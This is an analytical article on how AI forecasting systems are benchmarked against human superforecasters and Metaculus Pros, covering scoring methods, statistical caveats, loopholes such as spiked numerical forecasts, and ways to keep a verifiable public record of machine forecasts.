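Dataset questions have no price, so the Institute estimates their difficulty from everybody's scores. It treats each Brier score as the sum of a number for the forecaster, a number for the question and some chance, and finds the numbers that fit all the scores best. Statisticians call this a two-way fixed effects model. An invented example with three forecasters shows how it links people who never answered the same question:

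| Average Brier score | 2024 questions | 2026 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.12 | – |
| Older model | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| New model | – | 0.18 |

The older model scored 0.04 worse on the 2026 questions, so the method treats those questions as 0.04 harder. The new model's score of 0.18 then corresponds to 0.14 on the 2024 questions, which is 0.02 worse than the superforecasters' score.

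This works only if the older model's skill stayed the same, but Zhang and Stadie showed that a model forecasts worse as its knowledge goes out of date. If half of the older model's decline came from outdated knowledge, the 2026 questions are only 0.02 harder, and the new model is 0.04 behind. Ageing models therefore make new ones look better than they are. The Institute limits the problem by leaving a model out of the difficulty estimates once it is more than a year past its training cut-off. But a comparison can still depend on a long series of other models. GPT-4.5 had no questions in common with the superforecasters, so the comparison between them ran entirely through other models.

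After subtracting each question's difficulty, the Institute averages the results and adds back the average difficulty of all questions, so that the total resembles an ordinary Brier score. It does this separately for market and dataset questions and gives the two scores equal weight. By August 2026, the superforecasters' 57 resolved market questions therefore counted as much as their 521 dataset questions.

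### A scale that moves

Since March 2026 the leaderboard has shown the result on a scale called the Brier Index:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100.

A perfect forecaster gets 100 on the index, and one who always says 50% gets 50. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, 2026) introduced the index and at first described it as strictly proper, but the post was corrected after two readers pointed out that it was not. On a single question, a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely expects a score of 58 for forecasting 70% and a score of 70 for forecasting 100%. The flaw matters little on a leaderboard with hundreds of questions, because the Institute averages the Brier scores before converting them to the index, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

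A more serious trap is that the constant changes as questions resolve. Dominus recalculated the market scores in August from the Institute's public code and 423,396 resolved forecasts, and found that the superforecasters' index had dropped although none of their forecasts had changed. The table below combines his figures with the April scores in Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). The adjusted scores in it are relative to the market price, and negative is better:

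| Market questions | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant (the market's average Brier score) | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| Superforecasters, Brier Index | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Leading AI system, Brier Index | 75.8 | 76.6 |
| Superforecasters, adjusted score | −0.017 | −0.017 |
| Leading AI system, adjusted score | +0.002 | −0.022 |

The best AI went from roughly matching the market price to beating it by 0.022, but comparing the index figures would give the impression that AI had barely improved and the humans had got worse. The Institute could prevent this confusion by publishing the adjusted score beside the index.

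### The announcement of July 2026

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems on the tournament leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi AI's system performed best. It breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for news on them, collects forecasts from several models and has another model produce the final probability. Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also close.

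The Institute tested whether each system was as accurate as the superforecasters. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.15 and 0.16 for two xAI entries, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's entry. If Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed 41% of the time. A high p-value does not show that the two are equally accurate, because a small or noisy test can also produce one.

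On market questions, Cassi became the first named AI system to rank above the superforecasters, but its lead was well within the margin of error. Cassi's adjusted score was −0.0220 and the superforecasters' was −0.0173. The 95% intervals, which Dominus calculated in August, ran from −0.0403 to −0.0055 for Cassi and from −0.0354 to −0.0016 for the superforecasters. The lead is therefore 0.0047, with a margin of error of about ±0.024. For comparison, Bastani and colleagues put the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, nearly two years of progress, at 0.03.

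AI's lead is broader on dataset questions. Seventeen AI entries ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary board in July, after AI first matched them in May. These questions suit AI because answering them well mostly involves looking up a long data series and calculating how often it has risen. The Institute said the July results were more consistent with parity than with AI being better.

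### The human side of the comparison

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected that AI systems were being compared with human forecasts made two years earlier. Thirty-nine superforecasters answered once, in July 2024, mostly alone, under time pressure and with little chance to revise. Good Judgment says about eight of them answered each question, while its smallest commercial projects use at least 16, who discuss the question and update their forecasts. Developers have also had two years to study the templates and sources of the dataset questions, which were new to the superforecasters.

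The Institute adjusts scores for question difficulty because the forecasts were made at different times, but it concedes that this adjustment becomes less reliable every year. For market questions, the adjustment also relies on the assumption that the market price was as hard to beat in 2024 as it is now. Dominus found that the mix of questions could affect how hard the market is to beat, because forecasters improve on its price most when that price is near 50%. But when he accounted for the mix the superforecasters had faced, their score changed by only 0.0006.

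The adjustment can't show what a team that talks and revises would have scored. Good Judgment is right that the 2024 exercise didn't measure superforecasters at their best. But the scores also combine the group's answers, which favours the humans. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 article pointed out that it compared a single model with the median of a crowd, which usually beats most of the crowd's members. That complaint applies less to Cassi, whose system is a small group of models.

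The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment expects the results of that round to become outdated too unless the format also changes. It has proposed a continuing contest in which participants update their forecasts and decision makers choose the questions.

### Many entries, one target

Another objection, raised by superforecasters in LEAP's early 2026 survey among others, was that the design made an early AI win more likely. One panelist writes in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". If 20 systems each had an independent 5% chance of beating the superforecasters by luck, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did.

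Something like this seems to have happened in 2026. In March, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary board, but three of them had dropped back by mid-April as more questions resolved.

The 50-day wait for the tournament board filters out some of these lucky starts, and 17 systems above the line are much harder to explain by luck than one. But the 17 results aren't independent. The systems answer many of the same questions and often use the same underlying models, so a favourable month can improve all their scores. They are also all compared with the same human score, so if the superforecasters were unlucky in 2024, every AI system looks better by comparison.

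### What the price is worth

Market questions were meant to be the harder test, because many concern one-off events with no long data series to extrapolate, but the organisers give forecasters the market price. Bastani and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-4.5 mostly copied it. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw, and it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

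Dominus calculated that a forecaster who always submitted the price in the instructions would have had a Brier Index of 70.9 in August. Copying the newer price from the day forecasts were due would have scored 72.3. About three-quarters of the leaderboard's 273 entries scored 70.9 or lower.

The Institute's own test models scored 51.5 without the market price, barely better than answering 50% every time. With the price they scored 68.1, but they would have scored higher by simply copying it.

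The scoring rule gives no credit for copying market prices, so copying cannot explain Cassi's score of 76.6 or the 75.6 scored by superforecasters, who also saw the prices. Good Judgment suspects that the top systems combine market prices "with extra steps". That remains possible, since a system could improve on a thinly traded Manifold price by finding a busier market on the same event.

Dominus also tested whether any entry had really beaten the market price. Of the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions, 442 did significantly worse than the price they were shown. Only Cassi and the superforecasters did significantly better, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 in separate tests. But across hundreds of tests, some entries will look better by luck. About 90 entries might have been no better or worse than the price, and chance alone should make about two of them appear significantly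 better, the same number that did.

Dominus then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction for running many tests, and no entry passed. However, a single excellent forecaster could not have passed. With 527 tests, a lone winner needed a p-value below about 0.0001, but Dominus estimated the p-values by redrawing each entry's questions at random 2,000 times, which cannot produce a value below 0.0005. At least six entries would have had to reach that minimum for any of them to pass. Cassi was far from the threshold in any case.

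Dominus argues that the uncorrected test is appropriate for Cassi and the superforecasters because other people had named them before he looked. This is convincing for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's reference group from the start, but less so for Cassi. The Institute singled out Cassi in July because it topped the leaderboard, and the August figures probably rest largely on the same resolved questions. A cleaner test would use only questions that resolved after the July announcement.

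### Who saw it coming?

Several groups had predicted when AI would catch up on ForecastBench, so the benchmark supplies a small track record of its own. In October 2025 Bastani and colleagues drew a straight line through the scores of the best models. In March 2026 Kučinskas and colleagues drew it again with newer data. LEAP published its panel's answers in February:

| Forecast | Made or published | Predicted date | What happened |
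|---|---|---|---|
| Trend line, dataset questions | October 2025 | June 2026 | Level in May 2026 |
| Trend line, market questions | October 2025 | March 2026 | AI ahead from 29 June 2026 |
| Trend line, overall | October 2025 | November 2026 | Probable parity, July 2026 |
| Trend line, overall (Brier score) | March 2026 | March 2027 | Probable parity, July 2026 |
| Trend line, overall (Brier Index) | March 2026 | May 2027 | Probable parity, July 2026 |
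| LEAP superforecasters, median | February 2026 | 2028 | Probable parity, July 2026 |
| LEAP experts, median | February 2026 | 2030 | Probable parity, July 2026 |
| LEAP public, median | February 2026 | 2033 | Probable parity, July 2026 |

The October line did well. It was four months late overall, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. Oddly, the overall date came after the dates for both kinds of question, probably because different models led on each kind, o3 on datasets and GPT-4.5 on markets, so no single model was strong on both.

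The March version was worse, though made only four months before the announcement. It missed by eight or ten months, depending on the scale. The two figures differ only because progress that is linear in Brier scores is curved in the Brier Index. The Institute's intervals allowed for uncertainty about the slope but not for the chance that progress would speed up. July 2026 still fell inside both intervals.

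Of LEAP's three groups, the superforecasters came closest to the actual result and the public was furthest from it. The medians alone aren't enough to calculate Brier scores, and the same is true of the AI Impacts survey's date for a famous proof.

The grades also depend on what event the forecasters meant. LEAP asked when AI would *beat* the superforecasters' score, while the Institute announced only that it could no longer tell the best systems and the superforecasters apart. A system with few resolved questions can meet this looser test because its margin of error is wide. A grader who required a clear overall lead would have left the LEAP question open in July.

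The economist Tyler Cowen and Nate Silver, who is known for his election forecasts, had also disagreed on a podcast about when AI would match top forecasters. Cowen expected it within one or two years, which was much closer than Silver's 10 to 15.

### FutureEval's fresh human forecasts

Metaculus started what is now FutureEval in 2024 to find out whether bots could match experienced forecasters. Many studies had tested this only on past questions. The main contest is a tournament that runs for about four months and has $50,000 in prizes (Metaculus, *FutureEval*, 2026). Metaculus has published a detailed account of the spring 2026 season, in which 173 bots took part.

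The organisers released one question every two hours, day and night, and closed each after 90 minutes, so nobody could wait to see how events developed or copy a crowd that had spent weeks on the question. Some questions had yes-or-no answers, such as whether Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on 1 May 2026 (it was). Others had numerical answers, such as the average US petrol price in April.

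To compare bots with humans, Metaculus drew 100 of the 327 questions at random and gave them to ten professional forecasters, or Pros, chosen for their records on its site. The Pros had three days for each question. They worked as a group and could read each other's forecasts and comments and revise their own, which addresses part of Good Judgment's complaint about ForecastBench. Bots answered during the last 90 minutes of those three days and could not see the Pros' forecasts.

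The organisers chose a team of ten bots by ranking all the bots on the other 227 questions. Picking the ten best on the Pros' own questions would have selected partly for luck on those questions and made the bots look better than they were. On yes/no questions, the bot team's forecast and the Pros' forecast were each the median of the members' probabilities.

Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions (9%), including one of the Pros' 100 and 29 of the 227 that only bots answered. If annulments fell at random, the chance of a split this uneven would be less than one in a thousand. Perhaps the organisers took more care with the questions they gave the Pros, or repaired flaws that the Pros noticed. The flawed questions mostly affected the choice of bots and had little effect on the comparison with people.

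### Head-to-head scores

Metaculus compares the teams with a head-to-head score. On a question that resolves Yes, it is

100 × ln(a / b),

where a is the bot team's probability, b is the Pros' and ln is the natural logarithm. If the question resolves No, a and b are the probabilities of No. Zero means that the teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the Pros did better.

Suppose the bots forecast 60% and the Pros forecast 80%. If the event happens, the score is 100 × ln(0.60 / 0.80) = −29. If it doesn't, the score is 100 × ln(0.40 / 0.20) = +69. If the true chance is 80%, the expected score is about −9 per question.

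Metaculus ranks the bots by peer score, which is the average of a forecaster's head-to-head scores against all the other forecasters on a question. The peer scores on each question add up to zero. Because each bot is compared only with others that answered the same question, Metaculus, unlike ForecastBench, doesn't have to estimate how hard the questions are. But a peer score depends on who entered, so a score of 15 takes more skill against strong rivals than against weak ones.

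Here are the results of every season with a Pro team. The last column translates each average into probabilities, by showing what the bots would have given an outcome that the Pros rated 80% likely:

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval | Bots' equivalent of the Pros' 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 71% |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 73% |
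| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 67% |
| April to June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 65% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 79% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6.0 | 80% |

The summary in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the last score with a p-value of 0.935 but no interval, so the interval here is calculated from the p-value.

### What the p-values show

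The bots clearly improved between mid-2025 and spring 2026. The change of 18.8 points is about four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be luck. When the improvement happened within that period is unclear, because the series has no Pro comparison for the second half of 2025.

Until then the bots had not been closing the gap. Their average got worse in two of the three intervals between the first four seasons, although Metaculus points out that the results were noisy enough to be consistent with a constant true score of about −15. Anyone who extrapolated that trend in the summer of 2025 would have been badly wrong about the next year. In July 2026 Good Judgment was still citing Metaculus's results as evidence that the Pros led "by a large margin", a claim that the spring analysis overturned six weeks later.

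The 2026 seasons did not show that bots and Pros are equal. In spring the one-sided p-value was 0.247, so if the two teams were equally good, the Pros would have a lead at least as large as the one observed about a quarter of the time. The spring data would also fit a true Pro lead of four points, and the summer data would fit even a lead of six. With a six-point lead, the bots would forecast 75% where the Pros forecast 80%.

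Wilson's p-value for the summer, 0.935, is two-sided, so it counts leads for either side. The spring p-value, 0.247, is one-sided and counts only leads for the Pros. Its two-sided equivalent is about 0.49, so comparing 0.247 with 0.935 exaggerates the change. Wilson's direct test of the change between the two seasons gave a p-value of 0.784, so there is no evidence that the gap shrank further over the summer.

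More seasons will make the estimate more precise, but only slowly. Given how much scores varied from question to question in spring, measuring the gap to within one point would take about 1,250 shared questions. At 99 usable questions a season, that is more than four years, and the bots will keep changing during that time.

The Pros also outscored the bots on 64% of the spring questions, but that alone doesn't show that they forecast better. A team that gives bolder forecasts tends to win often by a little and lose occasionally by a lot. In the example above, the Pros gain 29 points when they are right and lose 69 when they are wrong, so they need to be right 71% of the time to break even.

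### Teams and individuals

The human lead is clearer in individual rankings. When Metaculus ranked each Pro and bot separately on the shared questions, Pros took nine of the top ten places in spring. In summer they took six of the top ten, including the top four.

This ranking adds up scores, so it rewards forecasters who answer everything. In spring, the bot Preseen-Chestnut averaged 23.2 points on 71 questions, about as much as the fourth-best Pro, but came 15th overall. Adding up scores keeps a bot from reaching the top through luck on a few questions, but it also makes bots that leave questions unanswered look weaker.

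Combining bots helped up to a point. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pro team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse because they included weaker bots. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. An article about "AI forecasters" could therefore describe a near tie or a heavy defeat, depending on how many bots the writer counted.

Metaculus also enters its own bots, 65 of them in spring, and publishes their instructions and code. The bots have the same instructions but different models, which allows a cleaner test of what makes a forecaster better. Eight pairs of bots differed only in how long they reasoned, and the bot that reasoned longer won in every pair. If longer reasoning made no difference, the chance of this would be 1 in 256, though the pairs aren't fully independent because they all answered the same questions.

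### Spiked forecasts

Some bot makers exploited a flaw in questions about numbers. Forecasters answer these questions with a curve that spreads probability over the possible values, and they score more when the curve is higher at the true value. If the question asks for a count, such as the number of aircraft that Airbus will deliver in a month, the answer must be a whole number. A bot can then submit a curve with a spike at every whole number and nothing in between, which Metaculus calls a "porcupine distribution". This is much harder for people, who have to shape the curve by hand on a screen.

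Suppose the scoring divides the distance between whole numbers into four slices, only one of which contains the whole number. The spiked curve puts four times as much probability in that slice as a smooth curve does, and so gains up to 100 × ln 4 = 139 points from the same knowledge. If one bot in a team of ten used a spiked curve, the team would gain up to 26 points. A gain of that size on one question would raise the team's average over 99 questions by about a quarter of a point, as much as the Pros' whole lead in summer.

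When Metaculus discovers these questions, it switches them to a format that accepts only whole numbers. It also rejects probability curves that fall almost entirely outside the permitted range, so bots aren't penalized for their very worst numerical forecasts. The website stops people from making such forecasts too.

In spring, the bot team beat the Pros by an average of 3.47 points on numerical questions, but lost by 2.51 on yes/no questions and by 5.02 on multiple-choice questions. Without the numerical questions, the Pros would have led by about 2.8 points overall instead of 1.25. The samples are too small to show that bots are better at numerical questions, and the spikes are a reason to check each bot's curves before concluding that they are.

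### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is open to people and bots and has about 50 questions a season. In spring 2026 people took the top two places and an AI system from the company Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026). By 20 August a bot called laertes was leading the summer cup and AI systems held five of the top ten places, according to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). De Neufville, a forecaster, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people, and he has since started working with Preseen. When the summer cup ended in September, an AI system had won for the first time and another had come second, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

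Winning one 50-question contest is weak evidence of skill, as Aldous's simulated tournament showed, and when several bots enter, one of them is more likely to win by luck. The number of bots near the top is better evidence of their skill, and it is consistent with FutureEval, where the best bots and the Pros finished close together in the same months.

A forecaster's standing in the cup can also look very different depending on which entrants are counted. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a summary of Metaculus's analyses, reports that one of Metaculus's own simple bots came 33rd of 1,130 in spring 2026, in the top 3%. But most entrants had answered only a few of the questions. Among the 54 forecasters who answered more than three-quarters of them, the bot was also 33rd, in the bottom half.

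## Keeping a public record of machine forecasts: Bright Line Watch and what an entry needs

Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute archive the forecasts in their own tests, but anyone can now buy an AI forecast outside a tournament. In July 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, asked FutureSearch's system how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. The forecast was 7%, with reasons and 212 sources. It took five minutes and cost him $8. Preseen's competing system gave 8.8%. To get credit in 2040, either company will need evidence of what its system forecast in 2026.

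Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists that monitors American democracy, published a record of machine forecasts with its report *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026). In July, 568 political scientists gave probabilities for six events that would threaten democracy, such as the president suspending habeas corpus, the right to challenge a detention in court. The group compared their answers with those of Metaculus's forecasters and of AI systems from Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch. It also compared Metaculus with the AI systems on a longer list of questions, 26 about 2025–2026 and 38 about 2027–2028.

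Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026), a separate page, lists the forecasts and the reasons for them. Mantic's system made its forecasts on 16 June, Preseen's on 8 and 21 July, and FutureSearch's between 7 and 27 July. The Metaculus figures are from 11 August. The AI systems' reasons appear as the companies supplied them, except for formatting. Yes/no questions stay on the page after Metaculus resolves or annuls them, so nobody can improve a system's record by removing its misses.

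A forecast's date matters because many of the questions ask whether something will happen by 31 December, and the chance shrinks as the deadline approaches. If the daily risk is constant, a 30% forecast on 16 June is equivalent to 23% on 11 August. Mantic and Metaculus could therefore differ by seven points while agreeing on the daily risk. Bright Line Watch adjusts for the time remaining when it tracks Metaculus's forecasts through the year, but it compares them with the AI systems' forecasts using unadjusted figures.

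### When the reasons changed the outcome

Some of the largest disagreements were about whether an event had already happened:

| Question for 2025–2026 | Metaculus | Mantic | Preseen | FutureSearch | Status in August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior military leader joins an election campaign or takes a civilian executive post | 7% | 24% | 100% | 99% | Yes |
| Firm gets a $100 million benefit after $1 million goes to a group linked to the president | 13% | 31% | 97% | 92% | Yes |
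| A state loses its law against lawsuits meant to silence critics | 3% | 5% | 98% | 61% | Open |
| Justice Department announces a case against a leading opposition figure | 45% | 41% | 84% | 89% | Open |
| Administration alters or delays a major economic statistic | 25% | 14% | 38% | 85% | Open |
| Official tells law enforcement not to enforce a court order | 19% | 8% | 67% | 14% | Open |

Preseen's and FutureSearch's systems had found that Nancy Lacore, a former vice admiral, filed to run for Congress on 20 January, less than six months after leaving active duty. Her filing met the criteria, and Metaculus resolved the question as Yes. On the second question, their evidence included a contract for GEO Group, which had given $1 million to a political fund linked to President Trump. Metaculus also resolved that question as Yes.

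On the Lacore question, FutureSearch's Brier score would be 0.0001 and the Metaculus crowd's 0.86. But Lacore had filed about six months before the AI systems answered, so the gap measures how well each side had followed the news. Noticing what the crowd had missed is useful, but it is a different skill from forecasting. Bright Line Watch labels each question with the date Metaculus recorded the result, and discloses this. A full entry should also give the date of the event, so that a grader can separate the two skills.

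The reasons the AI systems gave also led Metaculus to annul a question about mergers. The systems cited past deals, such as Capital One's purchase of Discover, and Metaculus concluded that the question's criteria misdescribed how the government reviews mergers and depended on information that isn't public.

For the four open questions in the table, Bright Line Watch judged the AI systems' evidence too weak to recommend a resolution. That judgment may well be right, but the group decided which evidence to pass on after seeing everyone's forecasts. A rule written in advance would let any forecaster submit evidence and have someone with no stake in the scores evaluate it.

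The report and the page's data notes don't list the underlying models, the instructions the systems received or the number of runs. An outsider can read the forecasts, score them and criticise the reasoning, but can't rerun a system or tell whether a company ran it once or 20 times.

### What an entry must hold

Running a system many times is legitimate if the operator combines the runs by a fixed rule, as Bridgewater's team did with its ten copies, but it allows cheating if the operator can pick a run after the outcome is known. Suppose a system's answers average 60% on a question but typically vary by ten points from run to run. An operator who runs it 20 times can usually pick a run of about 79% if the event happened, or about 41% if it didn't. If the true chance was 60%, this lowers the expected Brier score from 0.24 to about 0.10, although the system is no better at forecasting. The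 20 runs would cost $160 at the price Alexander paid. An entry therefore has to include the number of runs, every result, and the rule for combining them, which the operator must fix before the first run.

An entry needs the exact model version, the settings, the full prompt (the instructions given to the model) and the tools, such as web search. Without these details, nobody can tell whether next year's forecasts come from the same forecaster. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* that Claude Opus 5.5's predictions accounted for 35% of the variation in results at its lowest reasoning setting and 49% at its highest. Companies also update models without renaming them, so the name alone doesn't identify the system.

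A list of the documents the system retrieved shows whether it worked from evidence or copied a market price. Web pages change, so the entry should include saved copies of these documents and of the source that will settle the question, not just their addresses.

The entry should contain the full text of the question as well as a link to it. Metaculus mistakenly recorded a Yes on a Bright Line Watch question about sending troops to American cities, then annulled the question and relaunched it. A forecast that only links to "the question about troops" could refer to either version. The entry also has to include the scoring rule and whether later updates count, since either choice can change who scores better.

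Finally, the entry needs the time of the forecast to the minute, from a clock that the operator doesn't control.

### Sealing a forecast

A company that sells forecasts may not want to publish them while they are still valuable, and publishing also lets other systems copy them. The company can instead publish a cryptographic hash of each forecast, a short string calculated from the text, and use it later to prove that it had made the forecast. The same text always gives the same string, and changing a single character gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the string or to find a second text that matches it. A common method, SHA-256, produces 64 characters whatever the length of the text. For "abc" they begin ba7816bf.

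To seal a forecast:

1. The operator puts the whole entry in a file and adds a long random string.
2. The operator calculates the file's hash and sends it to a timestamping service, which adds the time and signs both.
3. The operator publishes the hash and the signed timestamp.
4. After the question resolves, the operator publishes the file. Anyone can recalculate the hash and check that it matches.

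The random string stops people from guessing the contents. If the file contained only a known question and a whole-number percentage, a reader could hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matched.

The timestamp proves that the file existed by a certain time, but not that an AI system wrote it. A person could have written the forecast and attributed it to the system. To rule that out, an independent group has to run the system or obtain logs from the company that hosts the model.

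Sealing also doesn't stop an operator from sealing many forecasts and revealing only the good ones. For every yes/no question, they could seal one forecast of 10% and another of 90%, then open whichever did better. The opened forecast would always have a Brier score of 0.01, even if the operator knew nothing about the question.

The remedy is for the operator to give an independent registry the complete list of questions before sealing any files, with one file per question and a date for opening them all. A second file for the same question, or a file left unopened, would then visibly break the rules. Leading medical journals adopted a similar rule in 2005, when they began refusing to publish clinical trials that had not been registered at the start.

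The registry must also give any forecast file that is never opened the worst possible Brier score, 1. If it instead treated unopened files as 50% forecasts, which score 0.25, a calibrated forecaster who always says 80% could cut their average score from 0.16 to about 0.08 by leaving every miss unopened.

An operator could still register under several names. With thirty-two companies, it could submit every combination of answers to five yes/no questions, and one company would get all five right. The registry therefore has to record who owns each entrant.

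### One entry, filled in

Here is an invented entry for an AI system's forecast about AI. It concerns METR's time horizon at 80% success:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | Will METR publish an 80% time horizon of at least 16 hours for any AI model between the time of this forecast and 23:59 UTC on 30 June 2027? |
| Criteria | METR's central estimate counts, even if METR calls it imprecise. "More than 16 hours" counts as Yes. If METR replaces its tasks, the set it presents as the successor counts. If METR publishes no new estimates in the period, the registry annuls the question. |
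| Source | METR's time-horizon page, which the registry saves on 1 July 2027 |
| System | Forecaster 2.3, with the dated version of its underlying model, at the highest reasoning setting |
| Prompt and tools | Full text attached; web search; spending limit of $8 per run |
| Documents | 38 web pages, with saved copies and retrieval times |
| Runs | Five, all counted: 44%, 52%, 55%, 61% and 70% |
| Forecast | The median, 55%, with no later updates |
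| Time | 5 December 2026, 14:10 UTC |
| Score | Brier: 0.20 if Yes, 0.30 if No, against 0.25 for a baseline of 50% |
| Operator's stake | Sells forecasts; has no access to unpublished METR results |

The threshold is demanding but possible. METR's figure in May 2026 was 3 hours and 6 minutes, so it would have to double about every six months to reach 16 hours by the end of June 2027.

The question has to say "METR publish" because a model's release and METR's result have different dates. Todd dates the three-hour mark to April, probably because he counts from the model's release, while METR published the figure on 8 May. The question has to name METR because companies also measure time horizons, with very different results. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates on METR's scale, extrapolated from other benchmarks, with what OpenAI and Google measure in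 their own work. At 80% success, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If the ratio for OpenAI held, 16 hours on METR's scale would be about 29 minutes on OpenAI's.

The last line of the entry matters because an AI company may learn how its new model performed before METR publishes the result, so a correct forecast from that company could reflect early access to the result.

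### Where FiveThirtyEight's grades went

An entry for 2027 has to stay available for a few months, but Alexander's question about colds needs a record that lasts until 2040. Such records can easily disappear, as the one at FiveThirtyEight did. The site, which Nate Silver founded in 2008, graded its own election and sports forecasts on interactive pages. *how to track and share forecasting performance* (2019) praised these pages but noted that the forecasts were far from perfect in many categories and needed benchmarks for comparison.

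When FiveThirtyEight moved to a new site in September 2023, ABC News promised that all its earlier articles would stay online. Disney, which owns ABC, closed FiveThirtyEight in March 2025. About a week later, links to its past projects led only to an outdated ABC politics page, according to FlowingData's *Access FiveThirtyEight resources while they're still around*. Those projects included the pages grading its forecasts. The articles also became unavailable in May 2026. According to a news report quoted by Lawyers, Guns & Money, only the section with data and code still seemed to open, and ABC declined to comment.

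Silver Bulletin's *Disney erased FiveThirtyEight* says that the Internet Archive, a non-profit library of saved web pages, still has the site's content from the Disney years. But an archived copy of an interactive page can lose its numbers, because the graphics load them from separate files. Similarly, a plain-text copy of Bright Line Watch's report shows "Rendering figure…" where the charts should be, although the group also offers its data for download.

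Silver Bulletin cites a Pew study that found almost 40% of links that worked ten years earlier were broken. At that rate, a page published today has about an even chance of still being at its address in 2040.

Operators should therefore deposit their entries with institutions that don't depend on their business, as the Good Judgment Project did at Harvard. If an operator also regularly publishes a hash of the whole register, any private copy with a matching hash can replace the original, because the match proves that nobody has altered the copy.

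### AI systems forecasting AI

A register also lets readers break down a system's record by subject, which matters because *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) concludes that language models' forecasting ability depends on what people ask them. AI itself may be one of their weaker subjects. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) argues that both human and AI superforecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem during the year. OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September, so that forecast has a Brier score of 0.90. One miss proves little, and some of the experts Alexander consulted doubt that there is a problem.

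Bansal and colleagues tested a narrower kind of forecast with far more data. They had AI models propose 288 ideas for changing machine-learning programs on eight tasks from past competitions, then ran the experiments. Five models had to predict each new score, given the existing program, its score, the idea and the new code. Dropping failed runs left 269 ideas.

Opus 5.5's predictions were the best, accounting for 49% of the variation in results. Claude Fable 5.1's accounted for 41%, GPT-6 Astra's for 38%, and those of two freely downloadable models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, for 18% and 13%. In 82% of cases, Opus correctly predicted whether a change would help or hurt. Performance varied widely by task. GPT-6 Astra's predictions accounted for 81% of the variation on one task and 2% on another, so even "machine-learning experiments" may be too broad a category for a track record.

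Bansal and colleagues also report that every model underestimated large changes. When the score moved by two units, Opus had predicted about 1.2 on average. This doesn't show that the predictions were too small, because changes that turned out to be large include many that nobody could have foreseen. Any honest forecaster would seem to underestimate those changes. The test that Mincer and Zarnowitz proposed for economic forecasts instead regresses outcomes on forecasts, and the slope should be 1. That slope equals the share of variation explained divided by the slope that Bansal and colleagues report, which for Opus is 0.49 / 0.61 = 0.80. When Opus predicted a gain of one unit, the average gain was therefore about 0.8. The same calculation gives 0.62 to 0.72 for the other four models, so all five predicted changes that were too large. This experiment therefore doesn't show that AI models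 share forecasters' general tendency to underestimate the speed of AI progress.

The models also showed no sign of favouring their own ideas over other models' ideas. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who wants an AI system to forecast its own maker's progress, although the experiments were small and tested only one way such a forecast could be biased.

Alexander found it hard to accept AI forecasts about a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down, enforced by cryptographic checks on data centres. His movement is putting its money and energy into such a treaty, but FutureSearch's system gave it a 1% chance and Preseen's gave it 2.2%. In Astral Codex Ten he decided that the question was probably not the kind AI superforecasters are good at, and admitted that he had rejected them the first time they really challenged his views. He may be right about the question, but only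 a scored record on similar ones could show it.

### Questions with a condition

AI systems also have a limited track record on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. These are often the most useful questions for decision makers, who want to know what a policy will lead to. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but still ranked AI below top superforecasters on these questions. The Institute is preparing a benchmark.

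Bright Line Watch asked FutureSearch's and Preseen's systems to assume that an attack on democratic norms had occurred and to estimate how likely it was to succeed. In one of its published explanations, FutureSearch's system didn't make that assumption. Readers can see the mistake because the system's reasons are public. The political scientists may have made the same mistake, but Bright Line Watch didn't ask them for reasons.

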